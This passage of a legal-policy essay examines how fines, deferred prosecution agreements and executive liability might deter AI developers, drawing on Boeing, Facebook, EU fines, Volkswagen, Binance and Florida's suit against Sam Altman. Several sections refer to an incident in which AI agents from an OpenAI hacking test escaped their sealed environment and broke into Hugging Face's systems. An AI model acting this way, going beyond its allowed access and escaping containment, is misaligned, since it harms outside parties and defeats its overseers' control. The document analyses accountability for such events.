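The best argument for DPAs comes from Arlen and Kahan and doesn't depend on Breuer's claim. They reason that a prosecutor who can offer something better than conviction has a way to get the company's help, and that without this help many crimes by its employees would never come to light. On this argument, a DPA can raise p, the chance that a harm leads to payment, even if it lowers the payment. In Shirley's account, Jennifer Arlen and Cindy Alexander go further in a 2018 chapter and argue that the form of the settlement makes little difference to what a company suffers, because its reputation depends on what it did, what kind of business it is in and how it behaved afterwards. Companies that fight hard to avoid a plea evidently think the form matters, though some may be guarding against private lawsuits, in which a conviction can serve as evidence.

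Arlen and Kahan also argue, more importantly for AI, that a DPA can create duties that the general law does not impose, and that prosecutors can act on a breach without proving another crime. After a conviction, prosecutors must prove a new crime to punish the company again. Under a DPA, a developer could promise never to run hacking tests with safeguards switched off on a network that has a route to the internet. If it broke that promise, prosecutors would not need to prove that an employee knew where the agents had gone. Boeing lost the protection of its first agreement this way. Its compliance programme was inadequate, and nobody had to prove a second fraud.

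Prosecutors need a plausible charge to get such a promise, and they may not have one when an AI system hacks on its own. A company whose lawyers expect an acquittal has little reason to sign. State attorneys general may have more leverage under the general ban on unfair business practices, because they can ask a judge to write similar duties into a civil settlement. The judge could then enforce those duties as a court order, even after the officials who negotiated them had left office.

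## How fines compare with revenue

All three of Boeing's agreements with the Justice Department contained the same fine, $243.6 million. The amount came from a federal formula that judges use to sentence companies and that prosecutors and defence lawyers use as a starting point in negotiations. The fine for an AI developer charged with hacking would start from the same formula.

### The American formula

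Under Chapter 8 of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), the judge begins with a base fine, which is the largest of three sums: an amount from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offence, the company's gain from the offence, or the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then works out a culpability score, which starts at 5 and rises or falls with the company's conduct.

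| What the company did | Points |
|---|---|
| Managers took part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it | +1 to +5, rising with the number of employees |
| Committed a similar offence in the past ten years | +1 or +2 |
| Broke a court order or the terms of its probation | +1 or +2 |
| Obstructed justice | +3 |
| Had an effective compliance programme | −3 |
| Reported itself promptly, cooperated and accepted responsibility | −5 |
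| Cooperated and accepted responsibility, without reporting itself | −2 |
| Only accepted responsibility | −1 |

The score sets a minimum and a maximum multiplier, which are 0.05 and 0.20 at a score of 0, 1 and 2 at a score of 5, and 2 and 4 at a score of 10. The judge multiplies the base fine by each, picks a figure in that range, and adds any gain that the company has not given back in another way. The U.S. Code (2011) caps the fine for a felony at $500,000, twice the gain, or twice the loss, whichever is greatest.

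Suppose executives at a company with 6,000 employees condoned a fraud that earned it $40 million and cost its victims $100 million. The base fine is $100 million. The culpability score starts at 5, rises by 5 because executives condoned the fraud, and falls by 2 because the company cooperated, for a total of 8. At that score the multipliers are 1.6 and 3.2, which give a fine range of $160 million to $320 million, but the statutory limit lowers the top to $200 million. If the company had reported the fraud before anyone threatened to expose it, the range would be $100 million to $200 million.

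The victims would also get their $100 million back, so the company would pay at most three times the harm. That deters only if the company expects to pay for at least one such harm in three. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that about one corporate fraud in three comes to light, so the maximum would be just enough to deter if prosecutors punished every fraud that surfaced and always obtained the maximum, but they do neither.

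The formula also accounts poorly for some harms. Law Insider's *base fine*, a collection of contract clauses, reproduces the passage that set Boeing's base fine at the amount the company saved on flight-simulator training for the 737 MAX. Boeing paid exactly that amount, a multiplier of one. The calculation did not include the 346 deaths. Under the *Manual*, a judge may consider loss of life when choosing a fine within the range, but loss of life does not change the range. Boeing agreed to pay the airlines $1.77 billion, so their losses were probably far larger than its savings, but a judge may leave out any gain or loss that would "unduly complicate or prolong" the sentencing.

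An AI break-in like the one at Hugging Face would lead to a small fine. Suppose the clean-up cost $5 million, prosecutors managed to prove that OpenAI caused the loss recklessly, no senior manager was implicated and the company cooperated. The culpability score would be 3, and the fine would fall between $3 million and $6 million. In April, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) adopted amendments that raise the amounts in the fine table, the highest from $150 million to $200 million, but they apply only to offences committed from 1 November 2026 and so would not cover a break-in in July.

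### What courts imposed in 2025

Of the 110 organisations that federal courts sentenced in fiscal year 2025, 78 had to pay a fine. The median fine was $500,000 and the average was $38.3 million, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission.

The gap between the average and median fine comes from a few very large cases. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's breakdown by type of crime shows $2.99 billion in fines, of which six money-laundering cases accounted for $1.65 billion. TD Bank's fine of about $1.43 billion seems to make up most of that. Without it, the average fine across all crimes would be about $20 million. Air pollution shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with 14 fines that averaged $37.5 million and had a median of $77,500.

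The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Chapter Eight Sentencing Components for Sentenced Organizations* records that judges reduced the fine in 23 of the 110 cases (21%) because the organisation could not pay it in full or at all. Most of the organisations were small, so these are ordinary examples of the judgment-proof problem, involving defendants more like a bankrupt contractor than a laboratory that has caused a disaster.

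Courts applied the full formula to only 36 organisations, partly because it does not cover environmental crimes. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* shows that none of the 36 had reported itself, one had an effective compliance programme, and five had obstructed justice. The first two figures are low partly because prosecutors often decline to charge companies that come forward, and a company with a good programme has a better chance of avoiding conviction, so few of either kind are sentenced.

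### Facebook's $5 billion

The best-known attempt to fine a technology company heavily in the United States was a civil case against Facebook. In 2012 Facebook settled with the FTC over misleading users about privacy, and the settlement order forbade it to do so again. In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the data of millions of users through a personality quiz. The FTC investigated and alleged that until at least June 2018, Facebook kept letting outside apps collect data about a user's friends, even when those friends had chosen stricter settings.

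Facebook had a financial reason to be lax about the data apps collected. Rohit Chopra, one of the FTC's five commissioners, voted against the settlement. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), he wrote that internal documents showed Facebook let apps keep collecting excessive data if they spent more than a certain amount on its advertising, and cut off apps that spent less.

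In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty, which the Federal Trade Commission (2019) described as almost 20 times the largest earlier privacy penalty anywhere. The penalty was 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion and 23% of its profit of $22.1 billion that year. Polonetsky (2019), in *Statement by FPF CEO Jules Polonetsky*, pointed out that it was also more than twice what a European regulator could have imposed under data protection law, which limits fines to 4% of turnover. Chopra replied that several violations over several years could have cost more than that in Europe.

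The $5 billion was very large for a corporate penalty, but the expected-penalty test compares it with what Facebook gained by breaking the order and how likely it thought it was to be caught. Chopra complained that the majority had not estimated the gain. He thought a rigorous analysis would put it well above $5 billion, though he gave no figure either. Facebook's revenue from 2013 to 2018 was about $162 billion, so if the illegal sharing raised that revenue by slightly more than 3%, the company took in more from the violations than it paid in the penalty.

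In 2012 the FTC compared Google's penalty for breaking a privacy order with what Google had gained from the violation. It estimated the gain at no more than about $4 million, and the penalty was $22.5 million. A penalty that large relative to the gain deters a company that sees at least an 18% chance of having to pay it. Google's penalty was tiny compared with its revenue, but it probably deterred more per dollar than Facebook's penalty for breaking a privacy order.

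Critics pointed to Facebook's share price, which jumped 10% in April 2019 when the company first said it expected a fine of $3 billion to $5 billion, according to The Week's *Facebook's stock actually jumped after FTC fine reports*. In July, when newspapers reported the vote, the company's market value rose by more than $10 billion, twice the fine. Miller described this as "entirely negating" the punishment in *Facebook's $5 billion fine adds $10 billion to company's value*. Axios' *Facebook shareholders breathe sigh of relief on $5 billion FTC fine* (2019) noted that the shares opened lower the following Monday.

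These share price movements are weak evidence of whether the fine hurt Facebook. The April jump came with strong quarterly results. A share price also reflects what investors already expect, so it can rise on news of a $5 billion fine if they had feared something worse. They had reason to, since Fox Business' *Facebook investors shrug off $5B fine, as critics blast FTC* (2019) cites a Washington Post report that the FTC had considered penalties of tens of billions of dollars. The rise does show that investors did not expect the settlement to reduce Facebook's future business much. At $584 billion, the company was worth more than a hundred times the penalty.

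### European fines against their legal limits

European law ties the maximum fine to a company's worldwide turnover. The maximum is 10% under competition law and the Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest online platforms, and 4% under data protection law. The table compares some of the largest fines on technology companies with each company's turnover in the year before the decision.

| Company, year and subject | Fine | Share of turnover | Share of the maximum |
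|---|---|---|---|
| Google 2017, shopping search (competition) | €2.42 billion | 3.0% | 30% |
| Google 2018, Android phones (competition) | €4.34 billion | 4.4% | 44% |
| Amazon 2021, advertising data (data protection) | €746 million | 0.2% | 6% |
| Meta 2023, transfers of data to the US (data protection) | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | 27% |
| Apple 2024, music streaming (competition) | €1.8 billion | 0.5% | 5% |
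| Apple 2025, App Store (Digital Markets Act) | €500 million | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| Meta 2025, consent to advertising (Digital Markets Act) | €200 million | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| Google 2025, advertising technology (competition) | €2.95 billion | 0.9% | 9% |
| Google 2026, search and app store (Digital Markets Act) | €890 million | 0.25% | 2.5% |

In 2022 the EU's General Court reduced the Android fine to €4.125 billion, and in 2024 it annulled a €1.49 billion fine on Google's AdSense business. None of the fines reached half of the maximum, and those under the newest law were far below that. One reason is that in competition cases the European Commission starts from the sales affected by the offence, multiplied by the number of years it lasted, and uses the 10% maximum only as a ceiling. In Apple's music streaming case that method gave about €40 million. The Commission thought this was too little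 to deter a company of Apple's size and added a lump sum of €1.8 billion.

Politics may also keep fines low. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reported that the EU fined Google in July despite the American government's tariff threats. The fines were the largest total yet against one company under the Digital Markets Act, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU fines Google US$1 billion, risking US fury* (2026), but they amounted to less than a day of Google's revenue.

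The potential penalty for not complying was much larger than the fine. Rao (2026), in *Google is facing a $1 billion fine*, reports that Google had 60 days to comply or risk periodic payments of up to 5% of its global revenue, about $55 million for each day of delay. *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (The Straits Times, 2026), published the same day, suggested that Google would probably avoid further fines because regulators were pleased with its progress. A charge that grows until the company complies gives it more reason to act quickly than a fine for past conduct, which it can treat as a closed matter.

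American penalties can take a larger share of revenue. TD Bank's $3 billion penalty was roughly 7% of its annual revenue, and Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety was about 9% of its 2025 revenue, the same share Facebook paid in 2019.

### Maximum penalties in the AI laws

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion a year by July. An even split would give each company $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, $5.7 million an hour or $95,000 a minute.

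| Law | Maximum penalty | Time a $50 billion company needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 10.5 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 10.5 minutes; 32 minutes |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | Under 2 seconds |
| Florida's consumer protection law | $10,000 per violation | 6 seconds |
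| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

At this scale, the exact maximum fine in a state reporting law hardly matters. The bill that New York's legislature first passed allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a developer with this much revenue would earn $30 million in just over five hours. The exact maximum in Illinois's SB 315 hardly matters either, unless its penalties are far larger than those in other states. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 instead tied the penalty for a violation that caused serious harm to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, up to 10% for a first violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million.

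The state laws mostly punish developers for failing to publish or follow a safety plan or to report an incident. A developer whose model did $2 billion of damage would face separate claims for that damage. But these laws are meant to influence the decision whether to report an incident, and the penalty for not reporting is the smaller one.

The European figure is the only one in the table large enough to justify serious precautions by itself. The safeguards in the example cost $50 million and reduce the chance of a disaster by 8 percentage points, so a penalty imposed after every disaster would have to reach $625 million to make them worth buying. A full 3% fine on a $50 billion company would be $1.5 billion, which would be enough if the company thought its chance of paying after a disaster was above 42%. The Commission is unlikely to impose the full 3%. In the table of European fines, penalties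 ranged from 1.3% to 44% of the maximum, and the same shares here would give a fine of about $20 million to $660 million.

Fast growth further reduces the maximum fine relative to current revenue, because the Act bases the limit on turnover in the preceding financial year. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $390 million. That is less than three days of revenue at a rate of $50 billion a year. An investigation that opens this winter will probably end after 2026, which would raise the limit.

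Under the Act, the Commission can not only fine a developer but also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. A developer that earns a large part of its revenue in the EU would lose more from a few weeks off the market than from the fine.

### What counts as one violation

The smallest sums in the table can become the largest, depending on what a court counts as one violation. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13 (PPC Land, 2026). If the court counted each of 20,000 children as a violation, the maximum would be $200 million, or a day and a half of revenue. Counting a million users would give $10 billion, or 73 days of revenue, while counting 50 misleading statements would give $500,000, or about five minutes.

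Courts sometimes count so many violations that the total penalty is large even when the maximum for each is small. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting about 275,000 violations at $1,250 each under a statute that allows up to $2,500 per violation. An appeals court reduced the total to $302 million in 2022.

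Multiplying a penalty by the number of violations can also produce absurd totals. The maximum for breaking an FTC order in 2019 was $42,530 per violation. At one violation for each of 50 million deceived users, Facebook's theoretical exposure was $2.1 trillion, more than three times the company's value. No judge would have ordered that, because courts weigh the harm to the public, the company's good or bad faith, its gains, its ability to pay and the need to uphold the agency's authority. The number of violations therefore mainly affects how large a penalty a judge could order and how much pressure the defendant is under when it negotiates.

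SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, but the total could be higher because a developer violates the law whenever it fails to follow its own published safety framework. If each of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California's Attorney General broke its framework, the maximum would be above $80 million, or 14 hours of OpenAI's revenue. A prosecutor might try to count each of the 700 agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack as a violation, for a maximum of $700 million. OpenAI would argue that it made one decision, to run one test, and a court would have no precedent to follow.

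### What deters other companies

A penalty can influence companies that never pay it, which lawyers call general deterrence. In a 2013 review of the evidence on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the severity of the punishment, whereas in the simple model of deterrence, doubling either has the same effect. Most of that evidence concerns burglars and drunk drivers, but a manager who expects to leave the company before any fine is imposed has similar reasons to discount its size.

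Evidence on companies is thinner. A 2016 meta-analysis of 58 studies of corporate crime, by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, found that punitive sanctions alone had no consistent effect. Regular inspections combined with advice to the industry seemed to reduce offending, as did other combinations of measures. The studies varied widely in quality and in the offences they covered, so the result gives reason to doubt that fines work alone but doesn't prove that they fail.

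Individual studies with better designs also suggest that inspections reduce injuries. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which let David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar uninspected ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

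A fine can also deter companies that were not fined, if they expect to be next. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine reduced violations statewide by about two thirds in the following year. Warnings without fines had no detectable effect. The mills already had to measure and report their discharges, so a regulator that began issuing fines could easily find the next offender. No agency has comparable data on AI laboratories, so if one of them received a heavy fine, the others would learn less about their own chance of being caught.

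Publicity can also deter violations, at very low cost. In 2009 the federal workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers penalised $40,000 or more. Johnson later found that after one such release, inspectors recorded 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within five kilometres. The agency would have needed about 210 more inspections to get the same improvement.

Loss of reputation can cost a company much more than the fine, depending on whom it harmed. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. They estimated that the companies' loss of reputation, measured by the fall in their market value after allowing for the fines and the corrected accounts, was 7.5 times their total legal penalties. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found that British financial companies' loss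 of reputation was almost nine times their fines, but only where the victims were customers or investors. When a company had harmed outsiders, its market value fell by no more than the fine. In 2005, Karpoff and two other co-authors had found that companies that polluted lost market value about equal to their legal costs, with no further loss for reputation.

The market may do little to discipline AI developers that harm outsiders. Customers punish a company that has cheated them because they expect it to happen again, but Hugging Face was an outsider to OpenAI's test. Some of OpenAI's business customers may worry that its agents will misbehave inside their own systems, which could reduce its sales, but that worry concerns the product they buy, not a test on an unreleased model. The legal penalty may therefore be nearly the whole penalty for harming outsiders.

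### The case against very large fines

If detection is rare and reputation does little to deter harm, the formula for the expected penalty gives enormous fines. The oldest objection to such fines is that the company may be unable to pay them, a problem the law professor John Coffee called the deterrence trap in 1981. AI developers reach that point sooner than their revenue suggests, because they spend most of their revenue, or even more than all of it, on computing power. A company with a 30% profit margin can easily pay a fine of 3% of revenue, but a company that is losing money would find it much harder.

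A second objection is that the cost of a fine can fall on people who weren't responsible for the offence. Shareholders pay first, and many of them bought their shares after the offence or own them through a pension fund. One of OpenAI's largest shareholders is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which held about a quarter of the company after its restructuring in October 2025. A developer that has to cut spending may also lay off employees who had no part in the offence, and it could decide to cut its safety team.

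The harm to shareholders is a weak argument against fines in general, since shareholders also collect the profits of wrongdoing and are the only people who can replace the board. The argument that customers pay is even weaker for a single large fine, because a company that could profitably raise its prices would already have done so. Customers do pay for liability that a company expects on each future sale, but then the price reflects the harm that the product causes, which is what economists want.

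Larger fines give developers more reason to adopt safeguards before an incident. More worryingly, they also give developers more reason to conceal an incident afterwards, unless the law offers a large enough discount for reporting it. If disclosing an incident costs a developer $20 million, and concealing it carries a one in four risk of the same cost, the developer saves $15 million on average by concealing it. If every penalty were ten times as large, it would save $150 million.

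Coffee proposed avoiding some of these problems by having the company pay its fine in newly issued shares, which would go to a fund for its victims. Because the fine takes no cash, it doesn't threaten jobs or customers, and it dilutes executives' holdings along with everyone else's. It would suit companies valued mostly for their expected future earnings. PPC Land put OpenAI's valuation this spring at more than $850 billion. At that price, a fine of 1% of its shares would be worth $8.5 billion, more than five times the largest fine the EU's AI Act would allow on revenue of $50 billion.

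## Whether executives answer personally

A fine paid in shares, as Coffee proposed, would cost executives only in proportion to the shares they hold. In the earlier example, an executive who owned a thousandth of a developer came out $890,000 ahead by skipping the safeguards, because his $1 million bonus outweighed his $110,000 share of what the company would have gained by using them. The safeguards would have cut the chance of a disaster by eight percentage points. To change his decision, courts would have to raise the company's penalty for each disaster by about $11 billion. A penalty on the executive himself that cost him about $11 million would have the same effect.

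Those figures assume that punishment follows every disaster. If it followed only one in five, he would have to face a personal loss of about $56 million to be deterred, which is more than most managers own. Prison deters people who could never pay that much. An executive also cannot pass a prison term on to shareholders or an insurer.

Some of the best evidence that personal liability makes managers careful comes from nineteenth-century banking. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England bankers around the time states began to shield a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Bankers who married after the change had less of their household's wealth at stake. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The study covers the risk of losing money, not of going to prison, and its banks were small enough that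 managers knew every large loan.

Personal liability can also discourage companies from reporting incidents. An executive who could go to prison over an incident has more reason than the company to keep it quiet. The Justice Department's leniency for companies that report themselves does not extend to the executive, who may be the person deciding whether to report.

### Whom prosecutors charge

Prosecutors also indicted at least one related individual in 62% of the cases in which an organisation received a federal sentence in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. Of the individuals charged, 54% were not high-level officials, 23% were owners, 13% were board members and 10% were managers or supervisors. The 54% may include people who never worked for the organisation.

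These figures mostly describe small businesses, where the owner is often the person who committed the crime. Judges applied the full fine formula to 36 organisations, and in 24 of them somebody with substantial authority took part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it.

Larger companies usually negotiate, and when they do, prosecutors charge individuals much less often. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, examined 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2014 for *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015). Prosecutors had charged officers or employees in only 104 of those cases, or 34%. Of the 414 people they charged, only 26 were chief executives and 28 were chief financial officers.

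Executives may avoid personal liability partly because a large company divides its decisions among many people. In OpenAI's test, one person may have decided to leave the safeguards off, another may have designed the sealed environment, and a third may have approved the restart on 7 July. A court might add their knowledge together to convict the company, as in the *Bank of New England* case, but it can convict each person only for what that person knew and did.

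The company also influences which employees prosecutors hear about. Since 2015 the Justice Department has tied credit for cooperation to naming the employees involved. The company's own lawyers usually investigate, and they report to its directors and senior managers. Even an honest investigation can favour the people at the top, because engineers leave a trail of messages and code, while a chief executive may only have asked why a launch was late.

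Prosecutors who charge individuals can still lose, as they did with Boeing's test pilot. In Britain, Tesco's supermarket business accepted a deferred prosecution agreement in 2017 and paid £129 million over inflated profits, but courts cleared all three executives whom the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) charged. The SFO's case against two former executives of the outsourcing company Serco collapsed in 2021, two years after a Serco subsidiary had settled. A company can find it cheaper to admit a crime than to fight the case, but an individual facing prison has a strong reason to contest the charge.

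### Who pays the executive's bill

An executive can be held liable in a civil case without proof of a crime, but the company often pays. OpenAI's and Anthropic's parent companies are incorporated in Delaware, like most large American companies. Delaware law lets a company cover an executive's legal costs, settlements, judgments and even fines in cases brought by outsiders, if the executive acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct served the company. In a criminal case, the executive must also have had no reason to think the conduct was unlawful. If the executive wins, the company has to pay the legal costs.

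Prosecutors cannot easily stop a company from paying its employees' legal fees. In the mid-2000s they pressed the accounting firm KPMG to cut off fees for employees facing charges over illegal tax shelters. A federal judge ruled that this violated the employees' right to counsel and dismissed the charges against 13 of them. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2008.

Insurance covers much of what the company cannot. Policies for directors and officers usually exclude fraud, but only after a final judgment, so executives who settle normally keep their coverage. When Volkswagen settled claims against its former managers in 2021 over its cheating on diesel emissions, insurers agreed to pay about €270 million of the roughly €288 million total. Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, agreed to pay about €11 million himself, or about 4% of the total.

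### Convicting executives who did not know

For a few American offences, prosecutors need not prove that an executive knew of the violation. This rule, called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, the president and general manager of a Buffalo company that repackaged drugs. The company had shipped mislabelled and weak drugs across state lines. Prosecutors did not show that Dotterweich was involved in the shipments, but the jury convicted him and could not agree on a verdict for the company. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Congress had put the burden on people in a position to prevent the danger, because customers could not protect themselves. Dotterweich received a fine and 60 days' probation.

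*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the doctrine to a much larger company. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses and then in a second. They wrote to Park about the second warehouse and found rodents there again on their next visit. Park argued that he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove that his position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he had failed to do so.

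The Court left executives one main defence, that they were powerless to prevent the violation. An executive who raises it must bring some evidence, and the government must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This defence was hard for Park to make because he had known about an earlier failure of the system he relied on. He was fined $250.

Sentences have remained light. A first offence under the food and drug law is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison. Most of the executives convicted this way have received fines or probation, including three from the opioid maker Purdue Pharma. Prison terms are rare. Four executives of the medical device company Synthes received between five and nine months for illegally testing bone cement on patients, some of whom died. Jack and Peter DeCoster, whose Iowa egg farms caused a national salmonella outbreak in 2010, each received three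 months.

Courts have confined the doctrine mainly to food, drugs and pollution, and it does not cover hacking offences. If Congress extended it to AI developers, a prosecutor in the Hugging Face case would not have to show that any executive knew where the agents were. An executive who could have cancelled the test would have a weak defence of powerlessness, even if nobody at the company knew how to contain the agents once it began. But a misdemeanour conviction would probably bring probation, a much smaller penalty than the equivalent of $11 million, let alone $56 million, unless it also ended the executive's career.

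### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that British regulators could rarely show which banker was responsible for a failure. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. Each bank must give regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can punish the manager in charge of that area, but they must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had first planned to put the burden of proof on managers, but it dropped that rule before it took effect. The regime now also covers insurers and most other financial firms.

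Britain's senior managers regime has produced few cases. By one early count, based on a freedom of information request, the Financial Conduct Authority had opened 34 investigations of senior managers and completed one enforcement case. In that case, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. They later banned him from senior posts over a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Both cases concerned Staley's personal conduct and did not test whether a manager is held responsible for failures in the area he runs.

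In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two main bank regulators, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620 for not checking properly that a supplier was ready to run TSB's new computer system. Abarca was the bank's chief information officer in 2018, when the move to that system locked many customers out of their accounts. The bank itself had paid £48.65 million in fines. The case resembles Anthropic's, in which an outside vendor left a test environment connected to the internet. Under a regime like the one for banks, a regulator would know whose job it was to check the vendor and could ask that person what they had done.

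Defenders of the regime say its main effect is on managers who are never punished. In a survey the Prudential Regulation Authority published in 2020, more than nine in ten firms said the regime had improved behaviour. Firms have a reason to tell their own regulator this, but the claim is plausible, since a manager who has signed a statement of responsibilities can no longer say the job was somebody else's. A legislature could require such statements from managers at AI developers without settling what counts as a safe model.

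### Volkswagen

The Volkswagen case shows how well prosecutors can do when they have documents, witnesses and an undisputed fraud. From 2008 to 2015 the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that switched on the full pollution controls only when it detected an emissions test. Volkswagen admitted this in September 2015, pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

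American courts imprisoned two people. James Liang, an engineer who helped design the software and then cooperated with prosecutors, received 40 months. Oliver Schmidt, who ran the company's environmental office in Michigan and misled regulators, received seven years. FBI agents had arrested him at Miami airport on his way home from a holiday.

Prosecutors also indicted Winterkorn in 2018, alleging that employees had told him about the cheating in 2015 and that he had agreed to keep concealing it. He has denied wrongdoing. He never stood trial in the United States, because Germany does not extradite its citizens to countries outside the EU. Most of the others whom American prosecutors charged stayed in Germany too.

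German courts took much longer. In May 2025, almost ten years after the scandal broke, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud. The former head of diesel development was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, and another manager to two years and seven months. The other two, one of them a former member of the Volkswagen brand's management board, received suspended sentences. Winterkorn's trial opened in September 2024, but within weeks he had an accident at home and the court halted it. Rupert Stadler, who had run the Volkswagen subsidiary Audi, confessed in 2023 to letting rigged cars stay on sale after he should have known about them. He received a suspended sentence and had to pay €1.1 million.

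So the longest sentences went to people a few levels below the top. Neither Volkswagen's nor Audi's chief executive has served a prison sentence for the fraud, although Stadler spent some months in custody before his trial. Borders would be less of an obstacle to prosecuting the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, who live in the United States. But it would be just as hard to prove what they knew, and the Volkswagen engineers intended the cheating, whereas an AI developer might not intend the harm it causes.

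### Binance

Prosecutors did charge the head of Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Changpeng Zhao, its founder, majority owner and chief executive, pleaded guilty in November 2023 to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering, the same kind of offence as TD Bank's. He resigned and agreed to pay $50 million, while the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but flew to Seattle to enter his plea.

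Prosecutors asked for three years in prison for Zhao, and in April 2024 the judge sentenced him to four months. The judge noted that there was no evidence that anyone had told him about particular illegal transactions. Zhao could still be convicted because his offence was failing to build the safeguards. Forbes estimated his fortune at $33 billion at the time, so the fine was about 0.15% of it. He kept his stake in the company.

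President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025, and the White House presented the case as part of the previous administration's "war on cryptocurrency". The pardon forgives the offence and lifts the legal restrictions that followed from it, but it cannot give back the four months Zhao served or erase the conviction. An executive with political connections could reasonably conclude that the consequences of a federal conviction may not last. The president cannot pardon state convictions or cancel civil judgments that a state has won.

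### Florida's claim against Sam Altman

The most direct attempt to hold the head of an AI developer personally liable is a civil case under state law. The *Complaint* (2026) that the Florida Attorney General's office filed in June names Altman as well as OpenAI in nine of its ten claims. The nine include unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The tenth, fraudulent misrepresentation, is against OpenAI alone.

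Under Florida's consumer protection statute, courts generally hold an individual liable if he took a direct part in the unfair or deceptive conduct, and in some cases if he controlled it. To win civil penalties, the state must also show that he knew or should have known the conduct was unfair or deceptive, which is how the statute defines "willful". That standard is much lower than the knowledge requirement for a federal hacking charge would be.

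The state's best allegation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day, cut months of safety testing to one week, and went ahead after Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who had asked for more time. If this is true, Altman made the decision himself despite warnings. This allegation also most needs a witness, because the employee whom the state quotes at that point complains that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and does not mention Altman.

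Much of the rest concerns Altman's character. The state quotes former directors and colleagues who accused him of lying to the board, and it recounts his dismissal and return in November 2023. Courts generally do not let a plaintiff prove what a person did on one occasion by showing that he is dishonest in general, so a judge may keep much of this from the jury. The state also cites his public remarks that AI could be catastrophic as evidence that he understood the risk. Those remarks were about far more powerful systems than GPT-4o and would not show that he knew the chatbot could harm a teenager.

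Altman may also argue that a Florida court has no power over him. He lives in California, and in 1993 Florida's Supreme Court held that the head of a company could not be sued there merely for decisions he had made elsewhere on the company's behalf. That protection does not cover fraud or other intentional misconduct. Florida left Altman out of its fraud claim, so it may have to rely on its deceptive-practices claims to keep him in the case.

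No court had decided by early December whether Altman is liable. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that the state's claims depended on a federal children's privacy law, and Florida asked on 10 July for it to be sent back, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The federal court returned the case in September after finding that it lacked jurisdiction, as Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports. The dispute over which court should hear the case took about three months and did not address the merits.

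Florida then asked the state court for a temporary injunction against developing new models without independent safeguards. The motion uses the defendants' own warnings about AI against them: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, added that Altman could join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. OpenAI, not Altman, responded publicly to the lawsuit. In WIXY's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company concealed serious risks*, the company says that its models repeatedly urged the two alleged gunmen in the case to seek help, and that it has cooperated with the police.

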